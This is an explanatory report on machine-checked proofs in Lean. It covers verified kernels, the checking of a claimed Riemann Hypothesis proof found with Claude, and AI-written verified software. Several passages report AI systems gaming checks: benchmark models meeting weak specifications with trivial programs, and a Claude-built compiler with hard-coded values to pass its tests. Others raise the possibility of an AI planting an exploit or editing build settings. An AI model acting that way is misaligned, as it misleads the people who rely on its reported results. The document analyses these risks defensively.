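Two teams can formalise the same idea separately and then prove in Lean that their versions agree. Lean's kernel can check this proof, so nobody has to judge by eye whether two long definitions match. For example, AutoIP and Tau Ceti define the Moore–Penrose inverse, a substitute used when an operator has no inverse, in different ways. Both versions satisfy the same four equations, which have at most one solution, so the definitions agree wherever both apply.

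Agreement between two teams' formal statements is weaker evidence if both teams copied the same textbook or used the same AI model, just as two kernels can share a bug. Even when two statements are mathematically equivalent, it can take work to use a proof of one for the other. The original ProofNet benchmark defined "perfect set" explicitly, while a later version used Mathlib's own term, so moving a proof between them first requires proving the two definitions equivalent.

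Two versions may also disagree because the informal idea has more than one reading. In a Lean Zulip discussion, Chow accepted the usual view that every theorem can be formalised, but thought it much less clear that a formalisation captures everything mathematicians mean. A kernel could check a proof that statements A and C of the Navier–Stokes problem differ, but this wouldn't settle which one deserves the Clay prize.

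## How the Riemann Hypothesis proof was checked, November 2026

In October 2026 Lean's developers added two verified checkers to Lean, con-leche and con-ron, which are proof-checking programs with machine-checked proofs of their own correctness. Five weeks later a mathematician at Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he could not fully explain, and con-leche and con-ron were among the programs that checked it.

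### How con-leche came about

After the summer's kernel bugs, Lean's developers wanted a verified checker, but Mario Carneiro had not finished proving lean4lean correct. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he spent part of the leave he began in July looking for a quicker way to verify a checker.

On 30 July he asked Claude to turn nanoda into a checker that justifies each step. The program would translate every Lean expression e into a set, written [e], and prove facts about these sets in a small LCF-style system. Whenever it simplified e to e′, it would have to prove that [e] = [e′], and whenever it found that e has type t, it would have to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. Nobody would need to prove anything about the program as a whole, because each accepted proof would come with a justification in a simpler logic.

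After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to construct and pass around large statements about sets. It also had to work out types again before steps such as replacing `(fun x => b) a` by `b` with `a` substituted for `x`. In set theory this step is correct only if `a` belongs to the function's domain, which doesn't follow from the whole expression belonging to some set. Breitner abandoned the design but kept one part, which became lean-inductive-models, the tool that rebuilds Lean's inductive types from simpler ones.

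With con-leche, the proof about sets has to be done only once. In October, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) called con-leche the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

### What con-leche's proof establishes

The theorem about con-leche is that every environment it accepts, meaning its record of accepted declarations, has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type, and to each expression of that type an element of the set. Con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean, in which a true statement gets a set with one element and a false statement gets the empty set. It follows that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`:

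1. The model assigns the empty set to `False`.
2. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would assign that proof an element of the empty set.
3. The empty set has no elements, so con-leche cannot have accepted the proof.

The same reasoning rules out the bad theorem from the first section, `p → q` for all statements p and q. If p is true and q is false, a proof would correspond to a function from a one-element set to the empty set, and no such function exists.

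A checker with July's Collatz bug would accept some environments that have no model, so nobody could complete this proof for it. The proof rules out every programming mistake of that kind in con-leche. It doesn't slow con-leche down. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof, just as the overflowing memory counter made the official kernel accept one in August. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same bug, so checking a proof with both programs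 protects well against such bugs.

However, con-leche and con-ron both depend on the theorem about con-leche, and a person still has to read that theorem and decide whether its definition of a model is right. Lean's official kernel checked the theorem's proof, and that kernel had accepted false proofs a few months earlier. The proof is written in Lean, so anyone who worries about this can run other checkers on it.

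### What the proof has to assume

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory containing the model is consistent, meaning that it has no contradictions. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

If someone proved in Lean, without any assumption, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`, this would show that Lean is inconsistent and its proofs worthless. Con-leche applies Lean's own rules, so given enough time and memory, it would accept any proof of `False` that those rules allow. Proving that it never does would therefore prove in Lean that Lean's rules are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

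Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger theory can. According to *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory stays consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals are added. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual operations on smaller sets. Lean sorts its types into an endless series of levels, and Carneiro's proof uses these very large sets to model them. Proving the extended set theory consistent would require still stronger assumptions. Mathematicians accept it because they have worked with such sets for about a century without finding a contradiction.

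Carneiro's 2019 proof covered the logic of Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a new rule about structures, and *Lean4Lean* notes that the old proof no longer applies directly. Some people suspected that the rules for nested types were unsound, though Breitner thought the danger lay in the complicated code, not the theory. A verified checker addresses both worries, because its proof can succeed only if the rules it applies are sound.

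### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, it is the sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

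On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper, only a Lean archive in 14 parts. Volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The five main theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release doesn't cover the versions of the hypothesis for other families of L-functions.

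Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In a footnote, he admitted that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge said that a cynical reading of the timing was wrong.

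People announce proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and nearly all are mistaken. Mathematicians would normally have ignored a claim from someone who couldn't explain his argument and whose employer stood to gain from it. Mark Adams had advised auditors to assume malice in such a case.

### Questions set eight days earlier

On 12 November Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on his blog, Xena, for people to ask when someone claims that a proof "is checked in Lean":

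1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard wrote the questions with OpenAI's October release in mind, before Alpöge's proof was public, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers yes to all four. According to early reports, the checks were expected to take weeks.

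### The statement

Alpöge proved a statement that was already in Mathlib. It is short enough to read here in full, with an explanation beside each part:

```
∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- For every complex number s,
  (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is 0 at s,
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
  (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
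  s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

The definition uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition that s is not 1 matters because the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib has to assign it a junk value there, and the condition keeps that value from affecting the statement. The conditions don't contradict each other, since many zeros satisfy them all, including one near 1/2 + 14.13i.

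According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted this definition. That is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its Navier–Stokes statement, which its own systems wrote along with the proof.

People also tested the statement by deriving a known consequence from it. Robin's inequality concerns σ(n), the sum of all the numbers that divide n:

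```
σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n        for every n > 5040
```

Here γ is a constant, about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the bound of about 39,880. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality holds for every n above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers derived Robin's inequality in Lean from Alpöge's proof and an existing formalisation, and that the result passed a full comparator run. The derivation would probably have failed if a mistake in Mathlib's definition had made its version of the Riemann Hypothesis too weak.

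A reader doesn't need to believe that inaccessible cardinals exist to trust the proof, only that assuming them leads to no contradiction. If the Riemann Hypothesis were false, some n would break Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation would show this. That calculation could be turned into a Lean proof, which would contradict the proof that the inequality always holds. So if Lean's logic is consistent and Alpöge's proof is valid, the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

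### Building the project and comparing statements

Compiling a project this large takes a powerful computer. Buzzard recalled that when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

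Alpöge's files were public, so other people could compile them without Anthropic's help. By the time of the joint statement, dozens had done so and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Sutherland's build at MIT finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 from other libraries were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This comparison would have revealed any tampering with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. A later build in a sandbox without network access produced the same export.

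To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a challenge file for the five theorems, importing only Mathlib. Two separately written tools, comparator and a new mode of con-leche, compared it with Alpöge's project. The con-leche mode confirmed all five statements after checking 51,692 declarations from the challenge.

### The proof

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at Waterloo, reports a second set of checks that started from the files Alpöge had published. He also scanned every source file for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. Most of the checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, a 61.6 GB text file.

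| Check | Sutherland, 20 November | Rubinstein, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | No errors |
| List the axioms of the five theorems | Only the standard three | Only the standard three |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections | No rejections |
| Run nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Accepted 1,484,729 declarations |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five | Not run |
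| Run con-leche on the export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Not run |

The totals for nanoda and con-leche differ by about one percent, perhaps because the two programs don't count declarations in the same way.

The five modules that at first failed in lean4lean contained long calculations that exceeded its default step limit, and they passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof, neither accepting nor rejecting it, because they didn't support one kind of inductive type that it uses. A newer con-leche accepted the proof that evening, and according to Maier, con-ron had accepted it too by 22 November.

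Lean's official kernel, which uses a single thread, took much longer. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November it had not yet finished checking the full export. Comparator's kernel stages were also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. But the joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Either somebody had finished a run that Maier didn't know about, or the statement listed the check before it was complete. Any gap in the evidence was small, because the official kernel had already replayed every compiled module on the first day, and several other kernels had accepted the export.

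The kernels mattered more here than in most projects because, as Maier notes, some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the checks Lean normally makes before the kernel sees a proof. A bug in one version of the kernel is usually absent from others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues, but August's unclassifiable type got past both the official kernel and nanoda. Con-leche and con-ron protect better against shared mistakes like this because their proofs cover the rules as well as the code.

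Claude had a part in nearly every stage. It found much of the proof, wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's correctness, and, as the coding tool Claude Code, ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. This would be a serious weakness if people had to rely on Claude's reports, but Sutherland published the exported proof, its fingerprints and the commands to check it, and other people have rebuilt the project themselves. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on the same file. The proof checker Nanoda also existed well before Alpöge's proof.

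Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that anything was fishy was "approximately zero". That seems right, because an invalid proof would have had to pass the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two programs with correctness proofs, all within a project open to inspection.

The case also supports the premise that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Alpöge's timeline for the discovery runs from 6 October to 16 November. Con-leche's check used at most three and a half hours of processor time, though compiling and exporting the project took far more. De Moura warns that the present method won't keep up as projects grow. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He wants more compact export files and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

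### Understanding the proof

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Its starting point is a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler setting using polynomials that are zero to a high order at many points. That technique comes from calculus and has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's note replaces it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

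Rubinstein began a guide to the argument almost at once. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and restricted it to the zeta function. The guide deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and from two estimates that it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

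These thirteen hypotheses are gaps in the written explanation, not in the Lean proof, which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A mathematician who reads the guide therefore knows that the conclusion is true but can't yet follow why. Someone like Efim Zelmanov, who wants to see the big ideas in a proof, would have reason to keep thinking about the problem. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that Terence Tao said on the day of the announcement that digesting the proof would take some time. Alpöge expects mathematicians to be able to simplify it massively, and he plans a proper paper and talks.

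### Who did what

Proof checkers don't record who had which idea, so the only evidence of that comes from Alpöge and Anthropic. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also credited Claude with the idea of setting the length of the chain of theta lifts to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

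People who read the same four-page note divided the credit differently. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge thought of the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Maier writes that Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea of using such a chain with a length that grows like a square root. Checking the proof with the kernels can't show which account is right, because the proof would be the same either way.

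Alpöge's note also claimed that a written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, said this length surprised him more than the claim to have proved the hypothesis. Alpöge later said on X that the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and apologised for the confusion. He agreed with critics of the code, writing, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The joke misled people about how the work was done but did not affect the evidence for the theorem.

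### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Before awarding the prize, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a paper were published immediately, the prize could not be awarded before late 2028.

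The waiting period gives mathematicians time to find mistakes in a traditional proof. Here, kernels had done most of that checking in a day. The requirement of general acceptance still makes sense, because the institute also needs a reliable account of who did what to decide who deserves the prize.

### A proof two hundred times shorter

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein says it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition is more than two hundred times shorter than the original 17 million lines, and much shorter than the 450,000 lines of scripts for the main text of Flyspeck. Most of the original was evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected.

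The shorter proof also allowed the slow checks to finish. On 26 November Rubinstein reported that all 794 modules of the compact edition compiled, that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every module on replay. Comparator then ran for five hours. It confirmed that the five statements matched the challenge file, and all six of its kernels accepted the proof: two versions of Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein ran comparator without its sandbox because his computers didn't allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

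This largely settled what the unfinished runs had left open. It also left less room for the kind of attack Thomas feared, in which an AI system hides a small exploit in an enormous file. Few people will read all 76,000 lines of Lean, but a small group could. Rubinstein's guide still describes the longer version.

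## AI-written software with machine-checked proofs, 2025 and 2026

An AI system can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do. If a proof checker's kernel accepts the proof, the reader has to check the specification but not the code. Proof-carrying code worked this way in 1996, with a single safety policy for every program a host received. Since then, teams have proved that systems such as seL4 and CompCert meet far stronger specifications, but each proof took years of expert work. By 2025, AI systems could write many shorter proofs of this kind.

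### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Lean accepts the proof:

```
def badSort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
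```

The condition `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each number is at most as large as every number after it. The proof is valid, and the program is useless. Adding one more condition may not be enough either:

| Specification | A program that meets it | Its output for [3, 1, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
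| Every number in it also occurs in the input | Repeat the first number | [3, 3, 3, 3] |
| It is in order, and each number occurs as often as in the input | Any correct sort | [1, 1, 2, 3] |

The last row is the specification people want. In Lean it takes three lines:

```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)            -- the output is in order
      ∧ ∀ n, (f xs).count n = xs.count n   -- each number occurs as often as before
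```

Only one output satisfies both conditions for a given input, since the smallest number must come first, then the next smallest, and so on. Here is a program that meets the specification:

```
def place (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => [a]
  | b :: bs => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: bs else b :: place a bs

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => []
  | a :: as => place a (sort as)
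```

The function `place` skips the numbers smaller than a and puts a in front of the first one that is not smaller. If the list was in order before, it still is, and it contains exactly one more a. The proof for `sort` is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is already sorted. For a longer list, the induction hypothesis is that `sort` works correctly on everything after the first number, a. Then `place` puts a in the right position, so the result is in order and contains each number as many times as the original list did.

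A reader who trusts the kernel can read only `Sorts` and skip the program and this argument. But `Sorts` sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one also satisfies it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

Larger programs need longer specifications. As a shortcut, Leonardo de Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one (*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, 2026). A person and an AI system write the simple version together, and the AI system writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, AI agents write a simpler restatement of each specification and prove that the full specification implies it. A reader who checks only the restatement may miss something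 that was proved, but can't come away believing more than was proved.

### How often AI systems succeed

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call generating verified code from a formal specification "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a description in ordinary language. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both pass most of the proof work to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether logical formulas involving arithmetic and similar theories can be satisfied.

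They gave each of nine language models a specification with the code and proof left blank. If the answer failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in all, or ten for the hardest set of tasks. The main results leave out tasks that failed quality checks:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one model | 82% | 44% | 27% |
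| Best single model | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | GPT-5, 30.9% | GPT-5, 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one model, arithmetic on very large numbers | 48% | 5% | 13% |

These percentages don't rank the languages by quality. The task sets differ somewhat, and Bursuc and colleagues think Lean probably did worst because the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics, not programs. A Dafny success also requires more trust than a Lean success, because no small kernel rechecks the result, and a bug in the solver or in the translation to its input could make Dafny accept a wrong program. A further 4,006 Lean tasks had weaker specifications, and at least one model solved 42 percent of them.

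The pipeline rejected answers that switched off the checker, for example with `sorry`, and the models could not edit the specification. Bursuc and colleagues had also prepared for a trick in which a model opens a comment in one blank and closes it in another to hide the specification between them, but no model tried it. When they read a random sample of successful answers, however, about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that an AI system had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the models had solved a different task from the intended one, in some cases with a trivial program that the specification allowed.

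Later systems did better, though the figures are hard to compare. *WybeCoder* (2026), which combines automatic solvers with Lean proofs, raised the score on Verina, one of the Lean sets, from 15 to 55 percent with a small computing budget. Its score also counts problems whose statements the system proved false. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7 percent. DafnyBench provides the program, and the model only has to add the hints the verifier needs. This is an easier task, on which the best model had scored 68 percent in June 2024. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran the Lean tasks on only 423 problems from three of the sources, selected as a high-quality subset.

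Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (2026) tests whole repositories in Lean and counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Otherwise, an agent could score highly by proving only the easy specifications, and the code might violate the ones it left unproved.

### lean-zip

The compression library zlib is written in C and is part of countless other programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, without any special training in theorem proving, produce a version in Lean called lean-zip. De Moura describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, then ran it against zlib's existing tests, which it passed. Next it stated and proved properties of the code. The fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the first, was still under way in February. In simplified notation, the main theorem was:

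```
for all data smaller than 1 GB, and every compression level:
    decompress (compress data level)  =  ok data
```

If someone compresses data within the one-gigabyte limit and then decompresses the result, the decompressor reports success and returns the original data. The limit arose because Claude's proof relied on a cap on the number of steps. By June 2026 the decompressor took its maximum output size as an input, and the theorem held for any data within that size, according to slides from Lean (2026).

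This theorem has the same kind of gap as "the output is in order". A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, as would a pair that used a private file format no other program could read. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a damaged or hostile file, because such a file may not have come from the compressor. Confidence that lean-zip compresses data and that other programs can read its files therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as zlib's test suite or further theorems.

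In April a programmer tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and looking for crashes. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on the parts that compress data and those that read ZIP, gzip and tar files. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs.

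The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each entry in a ZIP file records its compressed size, and lean-zip allocated that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks for this. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's archive reader.

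The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this sum in 64 bits, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1:

```
n       =  2^64 - 1
24 + n  =  2^64 + 23   →   23
```

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this through the same unchecked size field. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 before 4.29.1. That version, released on 14 April, turns such an overflow into an out-of-memory error. No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the bug, since every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

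The fuzzing result is good evidence for writing such code in Lean but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems. The fuzzers mainly looked for memory errors and crashes, and Lean rules out most memory errors even in programs without theorems. The archive reader had no theorems, and its own code had no memory errors either. kirancodes.me compares the case with a 2011 test of C compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

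### A dispute over verified cryptography

People also disagree about how much of a "verified" library its proofs cover. CE Labs (Cryspen on its own website) maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust that people wrote and partly verified. On 5 February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries (*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*). In one, a counter could wrap round to zero, which made the software reuse numbers that encryption must never use twice.

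Bhargavan (2026), CE Labs' chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verified libraries still have bugs, and that several projects had found them in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code. HACL\*, an older verified library, has 245,000 lines of source, but most of the bugs its users had reported in nine years were in 1,800 lines of unverified C. The team had also twice found mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan discussed two recent libcrux bugs, one of them his own, that were both in unverified code. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote, adding that he would like to hear of any.

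Symbolic Software answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes two wrong specifications and one false lemma. The library implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step expands a small number x of d bits by multiplying it by 3329/2^d and rounding. To round a division correctly in whole numbers, a program adds half the divisor and then drops the remainder. The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right amount for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329:

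```
standard:        (3329 · x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d        d = 1, x = 0 gives 0
specification:   (3329 · x + 1664)    / 2^d        d = 1, x = 0 gives 832
```

The second specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. If the lemma were true, every number of up to 12 bits (0 to 4095) would fit in a single bit.

By Symbolic Software's own account, the running code computed the right values in both places where the specification was wrong. A complete proof would have exposed the mistakes, because nobody can prove that a function matches its specification if it returns 0 where the specification requires 832. But the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant modules without checking them. The false lemma was also in an unchecked module, which the project's documentation listed as fully verified.

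Bhargavan's claim holds in a narrow sense, because none of the three faults made the running code wrong. But a module that the build skips is not verified, and the documentation shouldn't have said it was. He also wrote that all the code must be reverified before any change is merged, but Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned on the check for the slow modules. Symbolic Software's conclusion that nobody ever verifies these proofs goes too far, since its evidence concerns only particular modules. Symbolic Software also says that CE Labs closed its pull requests, blocked its account and later adopted its fixes. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in his post, but he asks reviewers to be patient and work constructively, and says the company has begun to make its documentation more precise.

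By the time of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the total had reached thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. It hardly matters to Signal users whether a bug is in verified or unverified code. A project that publishes proofs written by AI agents needs the same audit, and an agent can edit build settings as easily as a person can.

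### From the proof to the running machine

A Lean proof about a Rust program is really a proof about a Lean translation of it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how they checked cryptographic code from two production libraries:

1. A tool, either Aeneas (with its companion Charon) or hax, translates the Rust code into Lean. Each translated function returns a value, fails, or runs forever, so a proof has to deal with overflows and crashes openly.
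2. People write a specification by hand or take one from a library of formal cryptography.
3. People and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel checks every proof.

Klaus and colleagues' main example is a function that decides how far one round of a protocol may shrink a problem. It subtracts the final size from the current size, reduces the result if another input is due sooner, and caps it at a fixed maximum. With a current size of 20, a final size of 12 and a maximum of 3, it returns 3. Aleph proved one theorem that the result never exceeds the maximum and a second that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. As printed, the second theorem covers only rounds in which no other input is due, although the description doesn't mention this limit. The general claim is also true, but relying on it requires a different theorem. Klaus and colleagues list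 six theorems about the function as proved, but say elsewhere that four still contained `sorry`.

The AI provers handled branching and simple arithmetic well. People still had to choose the specifications, find the conditions that hold on every pass through a loop, and work out the harder algebra. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on the AI provers is thin, since it rests on the two theorems and some informal trials.

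The kernel checks only one link between what people want and what a processor does:

| Link | What a user relies on |
|---|---|
| What people want, and the specification | People who read the specification |
| The specification, and the Lean version of the program | Lean's kernel |
| The Lean version, and the Rust source | The translation tool, and the people who wrote any simplified model |
| The Rust source, and the machine code | The Rust compiler |
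| The machine code, and the processor's behaviour | The manufacturer's own checks |

The third link caused difficulty because Aeneas could not translate one of the library's general-purpose functions. Klaus and colleagues wrote a simpler version and verified that instead. They say the two are equivalent, but the kernel did not check this. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises hax for similar gaps between Rust and its translation, and Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions for which they considered the tool reliable. The fourth link affects secrecy as well as correctness. Bhargavan notes that compilers can turn code written to take the same time for every key into code that branches on the key, so an attacker who measures the running time could learn something about the key.

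*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes Jason Hickey's attempt to extend machine checking down to the hardware. In five weeks he directed AI agents that built a verified compiler, a small program to run several tasks at once, and a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture. Lean's kernel checks the link from the specification to the design files that the Lean code generates. Below that level, an equivalence checker compares circuits automatically. It connects two circuits to the same inputs and adds a part that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A SAT solver, which searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, then looks for any input that produces a 1. If none exists, the circuits agree.

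These comparisons cover the steps from the generated files to the hardware description that the chip tools read, and from that description to the network of logic gates. The kernel doesn't check them, because no public tool could import general hardware descriptions into Lean when Hickey wrote. Three different agents built the checkers, which gave conflicting results twice before the agents reconciled them.

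Kernel-checked proofs also covered only part of the design. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from Lean code with such proofs, and the other 614 came from hardware code that the agents had written directly. Nobody had manufactured the chip, and the estimated delivery date was May 2027, so the project provides no evidence about physical hardware.

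### Compared with tests and code review

Proof has its clearest advantage over testing when the author is untrusted. Suppose an AI system, or someone who has tampered with it, plants a fault that appears for just one value of a 64-bit input. Running as many random tests as the lean-zip fuzzers did would give about a one in 170 billion chance of hitting that value. Fuzzers do better when a fault creates a new path through the code, because they steer towards such paths. But a proof of the right specification covers every value, so code with the planted fault could not be proved correct.

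De Moura makes the same point about AI systems that aim to pass tests. He says a C compiler built by Claude agents contained hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite, and that any fixed set of tests invites this. He also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", but this is true only of the specification as written, and `badSort` satisfies a weak specification without breaking any rule. Testing still matters after a proof, because running a program on a few ordinary examples quickly exposes an empty output. Breen and colleagues found that passing verification and passing tests measure different aspects of generated code.

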